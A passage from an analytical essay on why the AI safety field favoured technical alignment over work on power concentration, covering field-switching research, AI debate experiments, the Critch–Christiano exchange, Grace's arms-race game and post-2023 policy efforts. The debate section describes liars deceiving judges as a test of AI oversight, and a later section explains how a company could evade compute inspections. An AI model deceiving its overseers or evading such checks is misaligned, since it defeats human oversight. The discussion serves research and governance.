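Myers also checked whether the grants changed what people studied. Winners might have been better scientists anyway, so he compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded within four to five years.

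All this measures how much it takes to persuade a scientist to move, which is different from how much output she loses by moving. She might refuse because she loves her topic, or because nobody working on the new one knows her. The published version of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) reports large switching costs, but also that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra expense. So paying scientists to move could be worthwhile even if they are very reluctant to do so.

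"The pivot penalty in research", published in *Nature* in 2025, provides more direct evidence about output. A team led by Dashun Wang and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University analysed scientific papers and patents and found that researchers' work had less impact when they changed fields, and that the drop grew with the distance from their earlier topic (Physics World, *Thinking of switching research fields?*, 2025). The team measured impact by citations, which are a poor guide to work against power concentration, because a memo that persuades a ministry to change a procurement contract may never be cited.

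It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI safety. Logic is far from politics, so a logician who takes up politics would face a large penalty if the penalty for changing fields grows with distance. And if the effect of a nudge on biologists fades in four or five years, a three-month policy fellowship may have little effect on mathematicians.

But a newcomer to most biomedical topics has to catch up with existing experts, whereas AI-driven power concentration has few. Myers links the high costs of switching topics to the intensive specialized training of modern biomedical scientists. These scientists also often have a laboratory organized around one topic. A theorist who needs only a laptop gives up less by switching and has less to return to when the grant ends.

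The field's history suggests that the difficulty of switching fields is not decisive. Nobody in 2013 had a degree in AI safety, so every mathematician who joined MIRI had changed direction to do it, and MIRI's reading lists and workshops made the move easier. Myers knows of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories, but AI safety funders have paid for people to retrain. The difficulty therefore depends partly on the support a field has built for newcomers. AI safety built more of this support, and built it earlier, for people moving into technical work.

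### How the AI safety community recruits

In 2022, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the culture of the AI safety community. In their 2024 paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they argue that communities interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one. They describe four activities that hold this community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

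These activities both build a community and produce its knowledge, and each makes the other easier. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who wants to think about the ethics of what she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and finds forums where people discuss how to do the most good. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the same forums in her spare time. If she then posts her own research, the next student will find that too.

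In Overthink's podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that many members of the AI safety community had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and that they had often read the same few books. Her team started from the grants of the FTX Future Fund, the short-lived philanthropy of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. That is a sensible way to start studying a loosely organized community, but it selects people a wealthy donor already favored.

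She also thinks the community would never have reached the public without hundreds of millions of dollars from its philanthropies. Her examples include $20 million grant pools that funded safety research through the National Science Foundation, an American government agency. Funding on that scale could completely change the recruitment model, since rich donors can pay for whichever kind of recruit they think is missing.

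Ahmed openly criticizes the field and regards much of the talk of AI killing everyone as hype. Her account of how people join is useful whether or not she is right about that. But it is a better explanation of why a set of ideas persists than of why a set of skills does. Forums, advisers and prizes could hold together a community of lawyers just as well. According to the paper, members have spread into policy organizations as well as companies and universities.

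In 2025 Shazeda Ahmed gave a talk on the rise of an "epistemic monoculture" in AI safety (Science & Justice Research Center, *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself*, 2025). People in the field disagree with each other more than that phrase suggests. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarizes interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how AI might go wrong and what the field should do about it. Many held what the interviewer called traditional views, such as that a takeover by misaligned AI is the main threat. But there was more opposition to these views than the interviewer had expected, and the field seemed more divided than an outsider might think.

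Seventeen interviews can't show how common each view is, but they do suggest that the community isn't filtering out everyone who doubts that misalignment should be the top priority. This range of opinion isn't good evidence that people in the community have different training, though, because people with the same degree can disagree about nearly everything.

Where the field developed may also have had an influence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside academia, and so escaped its baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. One strength of a university is that it employs political scientists even if its mathematicians see no need for them, whereas an independent institute has only the disciplines it chooses to hire.

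### An advantage made by history

Suppose an alignment researcher's advantage comes entirely from practice. She and a political scientist once had the same abilities, but by chance she went to a MIRI workshop and he went to a ministry. Her advantage is still real. If she switches today, she produces 4 units of power work and gives up 6.4 units of alignment work. Those numbers could have been reversed, but she should still compare what she can do now, just as she would if she had been born with a gift for logic.

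This doesn't apply to a student who has practised neither. If the field has an advantage in mathematics because it recruited mathematicians, it would be circular to tell her that it should recruit mathematicians because of that advantage.

The best reply is that she would gain some of the same advantage, because a field full of alignment researchers can train her well, whereas she may have to teach herself about power concentration. Suppose that good mentors let her improve by 10% a year in alignment, and that without them she improves by 5% a year in power work. If she starts from 4 units in each, after five years she can produce 6.4 units of alignment work or 5.1 of power work. She would then give up about 1.3 units of alignment work for each unit of power work. That is a reason to lean towards alignment, but a much weaker one than the veteran's.

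The difference can reverse the conclusion. In the earlier example, ten technical researchers and fourteen political scientists produced 100 units of alignment work and 42 of power work. With the logarithmic values used there, one more unit of power work was worth about 2.4 units of alignment work. The existing alignment researchers would have given up 2.5 units of alignment work for each unit of power work, so they were right to stay in alignment. The student would give up only 1.3, so she should do power work.

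Recruiting more alignment researchers can still be justified. If misalignment deserves three times the weight, a unit of power work in this example is worth only 0.8 units of alignment work, and the student should choose alignment too. The reason would then be mainly the importance of the problem rather than the skills of the existing staff.

A field can also acquire mentors. If the first few political recruits learn slowly because they have no one to teach them, they can still teach the next ones. The first few mathematicians also had to learn without teachers before they could teach others. A comparison of one student's output leaves out this benefit.

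### Telling fit from reinforcement

A field that stays 80% technical for twenty years could be one where 80% of the suitable people are technical. It could equally be one where recruits mirror the membership. Both predict the same steady share, so headcounts alone won't settle the question. Better evidence would come from situations where the two explanations disagree:

| Observation | If technical people fitted the work from the start | If the field reinforced an early focus |
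|---|---|---|
| Future researchers try both kinds of work before training | Those who later choose alignment are already relatively better at it | They do about equally well, and the gap opens with practice |
| A funder adds many political people at once | Later applicants are as technical as before | Later applicants become more political |
| Political scientists take over the judging of political applicants | Acceptance rates barely change | More get in, and they do as well as other recruits |
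| Lawyers found an organization to work on the same problems | It gradually fills with technical staff | It stays full of lawyers |
| An experienced researcher switches to political work | She remains less productive than her new colleagues | She starts behind and catches up with practice |
| Political members leave | Most had struggled with the work | Many had done it well but felt out of place |

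Both explanations can be partly true. Technical people might have been somewhat better suited to the field's first problems, and reinforcement might then have turned their small majority into a large one.

Several of these observations would also be easy to misread. Researchers who switch, like the technical people who have moved into policy since 2023, mostly chose to, and those who expected to do badly at politics presumably stayed. The success of those who switched would therefore make switching look easier than it would be for everyone else. Funders also tend to add political people when governments are becoming interested in AI, and that interest would attract political applicants even if recruits paid no attention to who was already there.

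Myers's method suggests a way around this. When a training programme runs out of money partway down its ranked list of applicants, those just above and just below the cutoff are about equally promising. A programme could follow both groups for five years and measure how well each does at technical and political work. If those who just missed out are relatively better at politics and those who just got in are relatively better at alignment, the training caused most of the difference. If the two groups still have much the same strengths, they probably had those strengths before they applied.

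## 2019 to 2022: objections from inside the field

Between 2019 and 2022, several researchers who shared the AI safety field's worries argued that the field had the wrong mix of skills or was ignoring part of the problem. Two researchers at OpenAI wanted social scientists to help with alignment itself. Critch thought the community had a blind spot about power. Katja Grace asked why people willing to attempt almost anything in mathematics gave up so quickly on politics.

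### Alignment experiments without any AI

The argument for specialization treats alignment as a job for technical people. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that part of the job requires expertise in studying people. Many alignment plans, including RLHF, rely on human judgement. People have biases, lack expert knowledge and can only think for so long, so the system will learn from their mistakes even if the machine learning works perfectly. Measuring how serious this problem is requires careful experiments on people. Irving and Askell wrote that most AI safety researchers focused on machine learning, which wasn't enough background to run those experiments.

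Their main example was debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The systems learn to win, and the hope is that true answers are easier to defend. If the question is where to go on vacation, one system might propose Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller can follow these arguments even if she hadn't thought of them herself.

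Irving and Askell suspected that debate would work only with judges above some threshold of ability, and they didn't know whether most people met it. A judge who drops a bias once somebody points it out would reward honest arguments, but one who likes hearing her biases confirmed would teach the systems to exploit them.

AI systems in 2019 couldn't hold a debate like this, so Irving and Askell proposed using people in all three roles. In their prototype, two debaters can see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge can't. One debater tells the truth and the other lies. They describe the picture and draw rectangles to show where things are, and at the end each can reveal a single pixel. The honest debater tries to narrow the area in dispute until one pixel is enough to expose the lie.

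Honest players won most of the informal games, but Irving and Askell didn't trust the result. A judge could ruin the game by giving both players 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, a task that is hard for a human liar but might be easy for an AI.

Irving and Askell also had two experts, one honest and one lying, debate theoretical computer science in front of a layperson. In the first debate, the layperson misunderstood the question, the honest expert didn't notice, and the liar won. In the second, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest expert. Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to find out whether some people are reliably better judges, whether training helps, and whether groups do better than individuals.

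### What came of the experiments

When Irving and Askell announced the paper, they wrote that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists. Later that year, Irving, Christiano and two colleagues tested debates on short, tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues say they wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Their early debates didn't work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their arguments.

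Most of the team's solutions were new rules. Debaters had to choose one disputed claim and spend the next round on it alone. They could also cross-examine an earlier version of their opponent, which didn't know what had been said since, and show the judge any contradictions. The rules helped, but a liar could still win with an argument so large that the honest debater couldn't find the flaw in it.

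Later results were mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) notes that early debates between people, with only one or two turns each, didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debate helped on questions about short science fiction stories. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researchers hired half of New York University's debate team for these experiments. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the researchers attribute the different result to letting the debates continue until the judge ended them, not letting the judge read any of the story, and allowing the judge to question the debaters.

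By 2024, language models could do the debating themselves, but researchers still needed to know how people judged the debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 human judgments. Two copies of the same AI model debated questions about little-known science and technology. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers. In groups that used weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. When weaker AI models judged, debate helped in some cases and did harm in others.

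These results support Irving and Askell on the main point. Whether debate works depends a lot on who judges and under what rules, and researchers can't find that out by using AI models as judges. So a psychologist may well have the comparative advantage in some parts of alignment.

That doesn't help with power concentration, though, and could leave it more neglected. Suppose the political scientist in the invented example could produce 4 units of alignment work a year instead of 1. For each unit of power work, he would then give up 1.3 units of alignment work instead of a third of a unit, so he too would have a reason to leave power work. Irving and Askell included political science and law among the fields they wanted to hear from, but they wrote mainly about aligning AI with one person's values, because even that was hard.

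### Several people, several systems

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes 29 directions for technical research and sorts them by how many people and AI systems are involved. Twelve concern one person and one system. The other seventeen involve several people, several systems or both, including one on ways for several parties to share control over whether an AI system runs at all.

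The report is about human extinction, and Critch and Krueger don't say which research directions matter most. But much of the work they describe is mathematics or computer science, which is a problem for any explanation of the field's focus that relies on skill. A mathematician who is bad at lobbying could still work on shared control of an AI system, so a lack of political skill can't explain why the field paid so little attention to such questions.

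AI safety researchers may have avoided cases with many people and many agents because those cases are harder. One commenter on Critch's 2021 post argued that nearly all research avoids them for this reason, and saw no need for a special explanation in AI safety. This fits MIRI's decision to start with one machine and one principal. It is a less convincing reason to keep working only on that case, especially for a field that chose its main problem knowing it was extremely hard.

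### Critch's filter bubble

Critch, a mathematician and former research fellow at MIRI, knew the community well. In *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, he says it was much harder to interest people around LessWrong in situations with many principals and many AI systems than to interest ethically minded AI researchers from outside. Some readers had told him privately that if a community so concerned with good reasoning didn't care about these questions, the questions probably weren't important.

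Critch instead thought the community was in a filter bubble. He suggested several causes besides deliberate silence about whose values AI would serve. Around 2015, prominent AI researchers such as Andrew Ng were comparing worries about advanced AI to worries about overpopulation on Mars. MIRI's friends were busy defending the idea that an AI system could be misaligned at all, and had little reason to complicate it by adding that people would disagree about how to use an aligned one. He also thought people tend to ignore a problem, or even deny it exists, until they can imagine a solution.

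Another objection concerned the community's attitude to politics. "Politics is the Mind-Killer", one of the most cited essays on LessWrong, warns that people "go funny in the head" when they talk about politics. It doesn't tell readers to avoid the subject, but someone who applies the warning to themselves may avoid it anyway, get less practice at thinking about it, and become worse at it. A community with this habit will also tend to attract people who dislike politics.

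In his replies to Christiano, Critch added a psychological explanation. He thought many members of the community were afraid of being manipulated. In his view, this fear strengthened their commitment to careful reasoning, which made them better at thinking about power. But it also led some to see attempts to shift power as manipulation, and so to avoid even thinking about how power works. Critch also saw disdain for people who were good at it. He thought that, as a result, the community counted on one aligned AI system to save the world and ignored the conflicts around it. He wanted members to become less afraid while still reasoning carefully.

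The evidence for all this is thin, and Critch labels parts of it as speculation. He says at least five people he respects told him they find it hard to think about topics where their friends or colleagues disagree with them. He counted 32 well-rated posts that cite the essay on politics, but a post can cite the essay without following its advice. He was more confident that the community was weak at thinking about power than he was in any explanation for it.

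But if the explanation is even partly right, the community's early focus caused some of its weakness in politics, and that part of the weakness can't have been the original reason for the focus.

### Better than whom?

Critch agreed that people in the community thought about the future more than the average AI researcher did. But he compared them with the most skilled of the people who shift the balance of power, because those people will shape what happens with AI.

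This standard could be used to argue for specialization, with mathematicians leaving power struggles to people who are much better at them. That argument works only if those people will use their skill to keep anyone from gaining unchecked power, and they may instead be the ones trying to gain it. A company's best negotiator has an enormous advantage over a mathematician in a power struggle, but she works for the company.

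### Christiano's reply

Christiano thought Critch had confused studying conflict, which alignment researchers did a lot of, with trying to shift the balance of power, which they mostly avoided. He argued that most of Critch's explanations were reasons to avoid trying to shift power. People who distrust politics may dislike taking part in it but still be willing to study it.

To support this, he roughly estimated that less than 2% of the work at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, was about scenarios with multiple AI systems. In the effective altruism and rationalist communities, he thought the share was more like 10% to 20%, including work on bargaining between AI systems and on alignment for several principals. He also thought these communities were nearly as interested in AI governance as in technical alignment.

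His numbers are impressions, and he admitted that the comparison was hard to make. Even if they are right, they show only that the community did well by the standards of machine learning, a point Critch had already accepted. A larger share also does not mean more work, since machine learning is a far bigger field.

Christiano agreed that the community spent less time on shifting power, and said that in his own case this was deliberate. He preferred "win-wins", especially reducing the risk of outcomes in which nobody gets what they want. He was sympathetic both to studying conflict and to shifting power, but thought that more work on conflict would do more good than more work on shifting power. In his experience, arguments about who should have power also derailed conversations about alignment perhaps ten times as often as discussions of conflict did. He was happy for other people to have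 those arguments, but wanted to protect alignment as a separate project that might need a lot of investment.

Christiano preferred win-wins because he cared about avoiding disasters that hurt everyone, and because he expected pursuing them to do more good. These reasons don't depend on what he is good at, and would apply equally to a brilliant politician. He also did not appeal to his earlier model of efficient and safe AI systems.

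Work on power concentration also fits awkwardly into his distinction. It looks like a win-win because nearly everyone gains if nobody can seize unchecked power, but any rule that stops a particular company or government from seizing it takes power away from that company or government, and somebody has to fight for the rule. A community that studies conflict and avoids taking sides can help design the rule but may not be much help in getting it adopted.

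Critch replied that the distinction didn't affect his main point, because he saw weaknesses in both activities. But he didn't want Christiano to change jobs. He encouraged readers to work for Christiano and hoped about ten people would, partly because he knew Christiano kept bargaining in mind while working on alignment.

### Commenters who did cite skill

Two other people in the discussion gave something close to the comparative advantage argument. One thought that building AI with the intended goals and working out how a competitive world would use it were both very important and unsolved. He wrote that he might have intelligent things to say about the first problem but had "nothing intelligent to say" about the second, and that this was the main reason he chose the first. The other had decided to specialize in alignment with a single principal. He left questions about many agents to others,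 such as the governance researchers at FHI, unless they asked him for advice.

By 2021, at least some alignment researchers explained their work this way. Their reasons are sensible for an individual, but each is incomplete. Someone who has always worked on alignment can easily underestimate how much he would have to say about politics after a year of trying. The second commenter named the people he was relying on, which most people who make this argument don't do, but he didn't say whether there were enough of them.

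### Grace's double standard

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Grace accused the field of judging technical and political difficulty by different standards. Grace works on AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers about the future. She imagines people who decide to design a godlike, perfectly good AI. It sounds extremely ambitious, but they are clever and the goal matters, so they try for fifteen years. When they give up, someone suggests trying to stop people from building dangerous AI. They reject this as delusional because it would mean coordinating a lot of people.

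Grace wasn't sure that any particular attempt to slow AI was a good idea, though she tentatively guessed that it was. She complained that people around her rejected all such attempts before thinking about them. She wrote that if they had taken the same attitude to technical work, Yudkowsky would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

She gives several reasons to think slowing AI might be easier than they assumed. Concerns about safety or ethics have slowed many valuable technologies, including human cloning and nuclear energy. Countries with quite different cultures have often ended up with similar restrictions, sometimes without an explicit agreement. She had no trouble discussing the risks of AI with strangers. And slowing something down takes less understanding than making it work, so even ignorant regulators could do it.

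Her evidence varies in quality. The history shows that restraint is possible. Her conversations with Uber drivers show that people will listen, but not that they will vote differently or that a legislature will act. She says that she sees only one part of a large community and that things may be different in Washington.

### Is slowing AI a race nobody can leave?

One common reason for pessimism was that AI development is an arms race, in which each side has to keep building no matter what the other does. Grace tests this with a simple game. Two sides each decide whether to build powerful AI. A side that builds loses 1 unit. If only one side builds and the world survives, the builder takes 10 units from the other side. If either side builds, everything is destroyed with probability *p*, in which case both sides lose 10 units.

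Suppose the other side holds back. Holding back too gives 0, while building gives

−1 + 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 9 − 20*p*

which is positive only if *p* is below 45%. Now suppose the other side builds. Holding back loses 10 whatever happens, because either the world ends or the other side takes everything. Building as well gives −1 − 10*p*, which is better as long as *p* is below 90%. So there are three cases:

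| Chance of destruction | Best choice if the other side holds back | Best choice if the other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Only the first row is an arms race. In the second, each side wants to do whatever the other does, so both will hold back if each is confident that the other will. Diplomats would still have to build that confidence, but they wouldn't be asking either side to act against its own interests.

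Grace made up the payoffs and worked through the case of a 50% risk. She points out that extinction would be far worse than 10 times the cost of the research. If destruction costs each side 100 units instead of 10, building alone gives 9 − 110*p*, and the arms race ends at a risk of about 8%. The 90% threshold doesn't change.

This makes political work on misalignment look more promising, because a misaligned AI is bad for whoever builds it. It strengthens the case for work on power concentration much less, because persuading people to give up an advantage is harder than persuading them that something will kill them. Someone who expects to control a powerful AI system and use it against everyone else sees a small *p* and a large prize. For that person the game is still an arms race, and better information about the dangers of misalignment may not change that.

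Slowing AI may also take less skill than keeping power spread out. A clumsy regulation that delays everyone achieves what Grace wanted. But one that delays everyone except a single company or the military makes power more concentrated, so regulation meant to keep power spread out has to be written more carefully.

### Did technical people lack political ability?

Grace's argument weakens the claim that technical people were bad at politics, because most of them hadn't tried it. Nobody had a record of success in alignment in 2005 either, and people took that as a reason to start. If they treated the lack of a record in politics as a reason to stay away, they were assuming the difference in ability that the comparative advantage argument depends on.

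The best answer to Grace is that failed technical work mostly wastes the researcher's time, while a clumsy political campaign can hurt everyone else who cares about the problem. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, who expected attempts to slow AI by regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety researchers as enemies. It can therefore be reasonable to attempt very hard mathematics with little evidence of talent but to ask for more evidence before attempting very hard politics. And even people who are equally ambitious about both may be relatively better at one.

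This is a good reason to be careful about launching campaigns, but not much of a reason to avoid thinking about them, which was Grace's main complaint. Technical work can also do harm when it goes wrong, as the dispute over RLHF shows. Grace also asks who "we" are when people say that "we" would damage our relationships with AI companies. Many people outside the AI safety community have a stake in the outcome and no such relationships to lose. Mathematicians can still stay in mathematics, but somebody has to find those other people and talk to them.

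The researchers could also have tested how good they were at power work. Suppose that the 4 units of power work a year in the invented example were an average, and that half of the ten technical researchers could produce 7 and the other half 1, but nobody knew who the better ones were. With one political scientist on power work, the best split gave 53.75 units of alignment work and 21.5 of power work. If all ten first spent a few weeks on a political project and the best five then moved to power work, later years would bring 50 units of alignment work and 38 of power work. That would be worth a few weeks of everybody's time, provided they chose projects where a beginner's mistakes wouldn't do much damage.

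## From 2023: technically trained researchers move into policy

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within a year governments wanted advice from career mathematicians and machine learning researchers. Some of them moved into policy, and their results there are a rough test of the claim that technically trained people are much less productive in politics.

The test is rough mainly because the people who moved chose to. In the last invented example, half the researchers could produce 7 units of power work a year and the other half only 1. If 80% of the better half and 20% of the weaker half switch, the switchers average 5.8 units, compared with 4 for the whole group. Those who stay would have averaged only 2.2 if they had switched. The switchers' results also look better because of timing, since a beginner in 2024 could get meetings that a professional lobbyist could not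 have got in 2014. Failures are also harder to see, because people who try politics for six months and give up rarely write about it.

### MIRI gives up on solving alignment in time

MIRI, which had dropped outreach for mathematics in 2013, went back the other way in 2024. In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy change, though it would still support some technical research. It had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time. It had also become somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to halt work on the most advanced AI for a very long time. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, stated the objective as convincing major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide. ("Frontier" systems are the most capable ones at any given time.)

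MIRI's move into policy is evidence that skill fit was not the main reason for its focus on misalignment. If it had been, MIRI should have looked for another problem that suited mathematicians, but it kept the same problem and changed the kind of work it did. Its political work is still aimed at misalignment, so the move did little directly for the neglected problem of power concentration.

Calling for a worldwide shutdown was also a reversal for Yudkowsky. In 2008 he had called strategies that need everybody's agreement unworkable, and a shutdown would need nearly everybody's.

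A reader of MIRI's strategy update pointed out that MIRI may have recruited its staff for technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment, and that the new work might need quite different skills. MIRI dealt with this partly by building new teams. Replying to a forum question from Roko, a member of its communications staff listed a technical governance team, a communications team and some work in Washington, which was limited by MIRI's legal status as a charity. The same person said that making the shift was a large part of why MIRI had looked quieter in 2024 than in 2023. MIRI could afford this organizational switching cost because it had reserves for about two more years at the end of 2024 (MIRI, 2024).

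So far, these researchers have gained attention and access to politicians. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Soares and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026, and Soares toured with the book he and Yudkowsky had written and spoke at a protest in San Francisco. By September he had also been on Tucker Carlson's show, as a guest on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentioned. That month Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks, and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules.

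MIRI deserves only part of the credit for that bill. Sanders has spent decades fighting billionaires and hardly needed its researchers to make him suspicious of AI companies. Still, the bill mainly addresses the risk MIRI warns about, and a senator and one of the best-known conservative broadcasters listened to researchers who had never run a campaign, though those researchers have not achieved a shutdown.

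### Testing models for a government

The British government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 and that November turned it into the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Geoffrey Irving, who had argued in 2019 that alignment needed social scientists, left Google DeepMind to become one of the institute's research directors. Christopher Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist from Oxford, became another. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the institute's American counterpart in April 2024, three years after saying he deliberately avoided trying to shift the balance of power.

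The British institute's researchers knew how to test what a new model could do, such as whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Ministers and civil servants supplied the money, the security arrangements and the agreements under which companies let the institute test models before releasing them. Neither group could have done the other's part. The institute hired a large technical team and tested leading models before their public release, which probably makes it the clearest success among these moves.

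It was a limited success, since companies took part voluntarily and the institute had no legal power to stop a release. It is also weak evidence that skills transfer, because a machine-learning researcher who leaves a company to test models for a government is doing roughly the same job. But the case does show that a state can make good use of technical people without turning them into politicians, provided somebody else handles the politics.

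### A bill in California

SB 1047 was a harder test because it needed legislators' votes. Scott Wiener, a lawyer and California state senator, introduced the bill in February 2024. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks runs, and the youth advocacy group Encode Justice, now Encode AI. The final bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors.

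Technical people helped with the bill's substance and lent it their authority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, publicly supported it. Wiener and the advocacy groups knew how to pass legislation, and they got the bill through both houses despite opposition from OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democrats in Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that its requirements didn't depend on whether a system was used in a risky setting.

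Newsom objected to the most technical part of the bill. Supporters had given a decent answer to this objection for months: nobody can tell in advance exactly what a large model will be able to do, and size is a rough warning sign. But they didn't have enough power to make a veto hurt him politically. Better mathematics wouldn't have helped, and it isn't clear that better lobbyists would have either, because so much of the industry opposed the bill.

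A year later, after a group of academics he had asked for advice published its recommendations, Newsom signed SB 53. This weaker bill, also by Wiener, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

CAIS also tried to hire for skills it lacked, making John Sherman its director of public engagement. He had worked in television and video production for decades and, by his own account, had known nothing about AI until a couple of years earlier. Transformer reports that CAIS parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language. An experienced political campaign would probably have reviewed his past podcast episodes before hiring him. People who lack a skill are often bad at judging it in others,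 so the advice to hire someone who can do the politics is harder to follow than it sounds.

### Checking a company's claim about computing

Some policy work requires technical training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues, describes technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. It covers verification, including how an outsider could check what a company has used its computers for.

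The Sanders–Casar bill shows why somebody needs this. As The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains, the House version generally counts a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a company owns 5,000 chips, each of which can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice manages 40% of that. Together they do

5,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

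and they reach 10²⁵ after 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. The company says that it trained a model for 40 days, which comes to 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations and is under the limit. It says its chips spent the next 50 days answering customers' questions. How could an inspector check?

She can start by counting the chips, using sales records and a visit. From the count, she can work out the most operations the company could have run in 90 days, about 1.6 × 10²⁵. The company could therefore have broken the limit, so she has to look at what the chips were doing.

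For the 40 days of training, the company can save a copy of the model at regular intervals, say 10,000 times, and give the inspector a digital fingerprint of each copy as it goes along. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model but would no longer match if the company altered the copy later. Afterwards the inspector picks some of the intervals, loads the copy from the start of each, reruns the training with the data the company says it used, and sees whether she arrives at the next copy. If 5% of the intervals are false and she checks 60 at random, the chance that she misses all of them is

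0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

so she catches the company about 95% of the time, for 0.6% of the cost of the original training.

A clever company could instead train the model in secret for 18 extra days and fit the whole improvement into a single interval. Sixty random checks would miss that interval 99.4% of the time, so the inspector should also rerun the intervals in which the model changed most. She has to allow for small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, but a cheat can try to hide within that margin.

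The 50 days of answering customers are harder to verify. The company could have been training another model that it never mentioned and for which no saved copies exist. To rule that out, the inspector needs evidence that the chips were serving customers, without reading the customers' private messages. A cryptographer or a hardware engineer might find a reliable way to do this, but a lawyer almost certainly wouldn't.

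Such work changes the sums in the argument for specialization. If technical governance lets the researcher in the invented example produce 8 units of power work a year instead of 4, each unit costs her 1.25 units of alignment work instead of 2.5. The formula for how many of the ten researchers should move, using logarithms as before, becomes

*x* = 5 − 3*n*/16

With fourteen political scientists already at work, 2.4 researchers should now move instead of none. (This treats the two kinds of power work as interchangeable. An inspection method is worth little if no law requires inspections, so the researchers may need the political scientists more than the formula allows.)

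David Karpf makes the same point about penalties in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei had compared independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, and Karpf replied that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

Technical researchers also lose out when they ignore how legislators write the rules. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (November 2026) described how conversations among safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area tend to end with "well I guess we need more regulation", as though nobody present could influence its content. Some bills would create licensed outside evaluators, and he had heard of draft conditions requiring them to be for-profit, to wait before hiring anyone from an AI company, and to take no money from funders connected to one. These conditions might exclude METR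 and Apollo Research, two of the best-known groups that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

His account of the drafts is secondhand, but it is plausible. Waiting periods and funding bans are common ways to keep inspectors from being too close to the industry, and a legislator could easily propose them without realizing how many qualified testers have worked at AI companies. Someone who knows the field has to point this out before the text is final.

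### A letter from 1,134 employees

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that progress, but they didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

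Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures at launch and called the names the real story. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. The list on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) soon reached 1,171, mostly with job titles attached. The titles mattered, because a government that wants to know how soon AI might automate AI research has few better people to ask. Hardly anyone near the top of the list is known for political work. (Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, is an exception, having been a professor of political science as well as statistics.)

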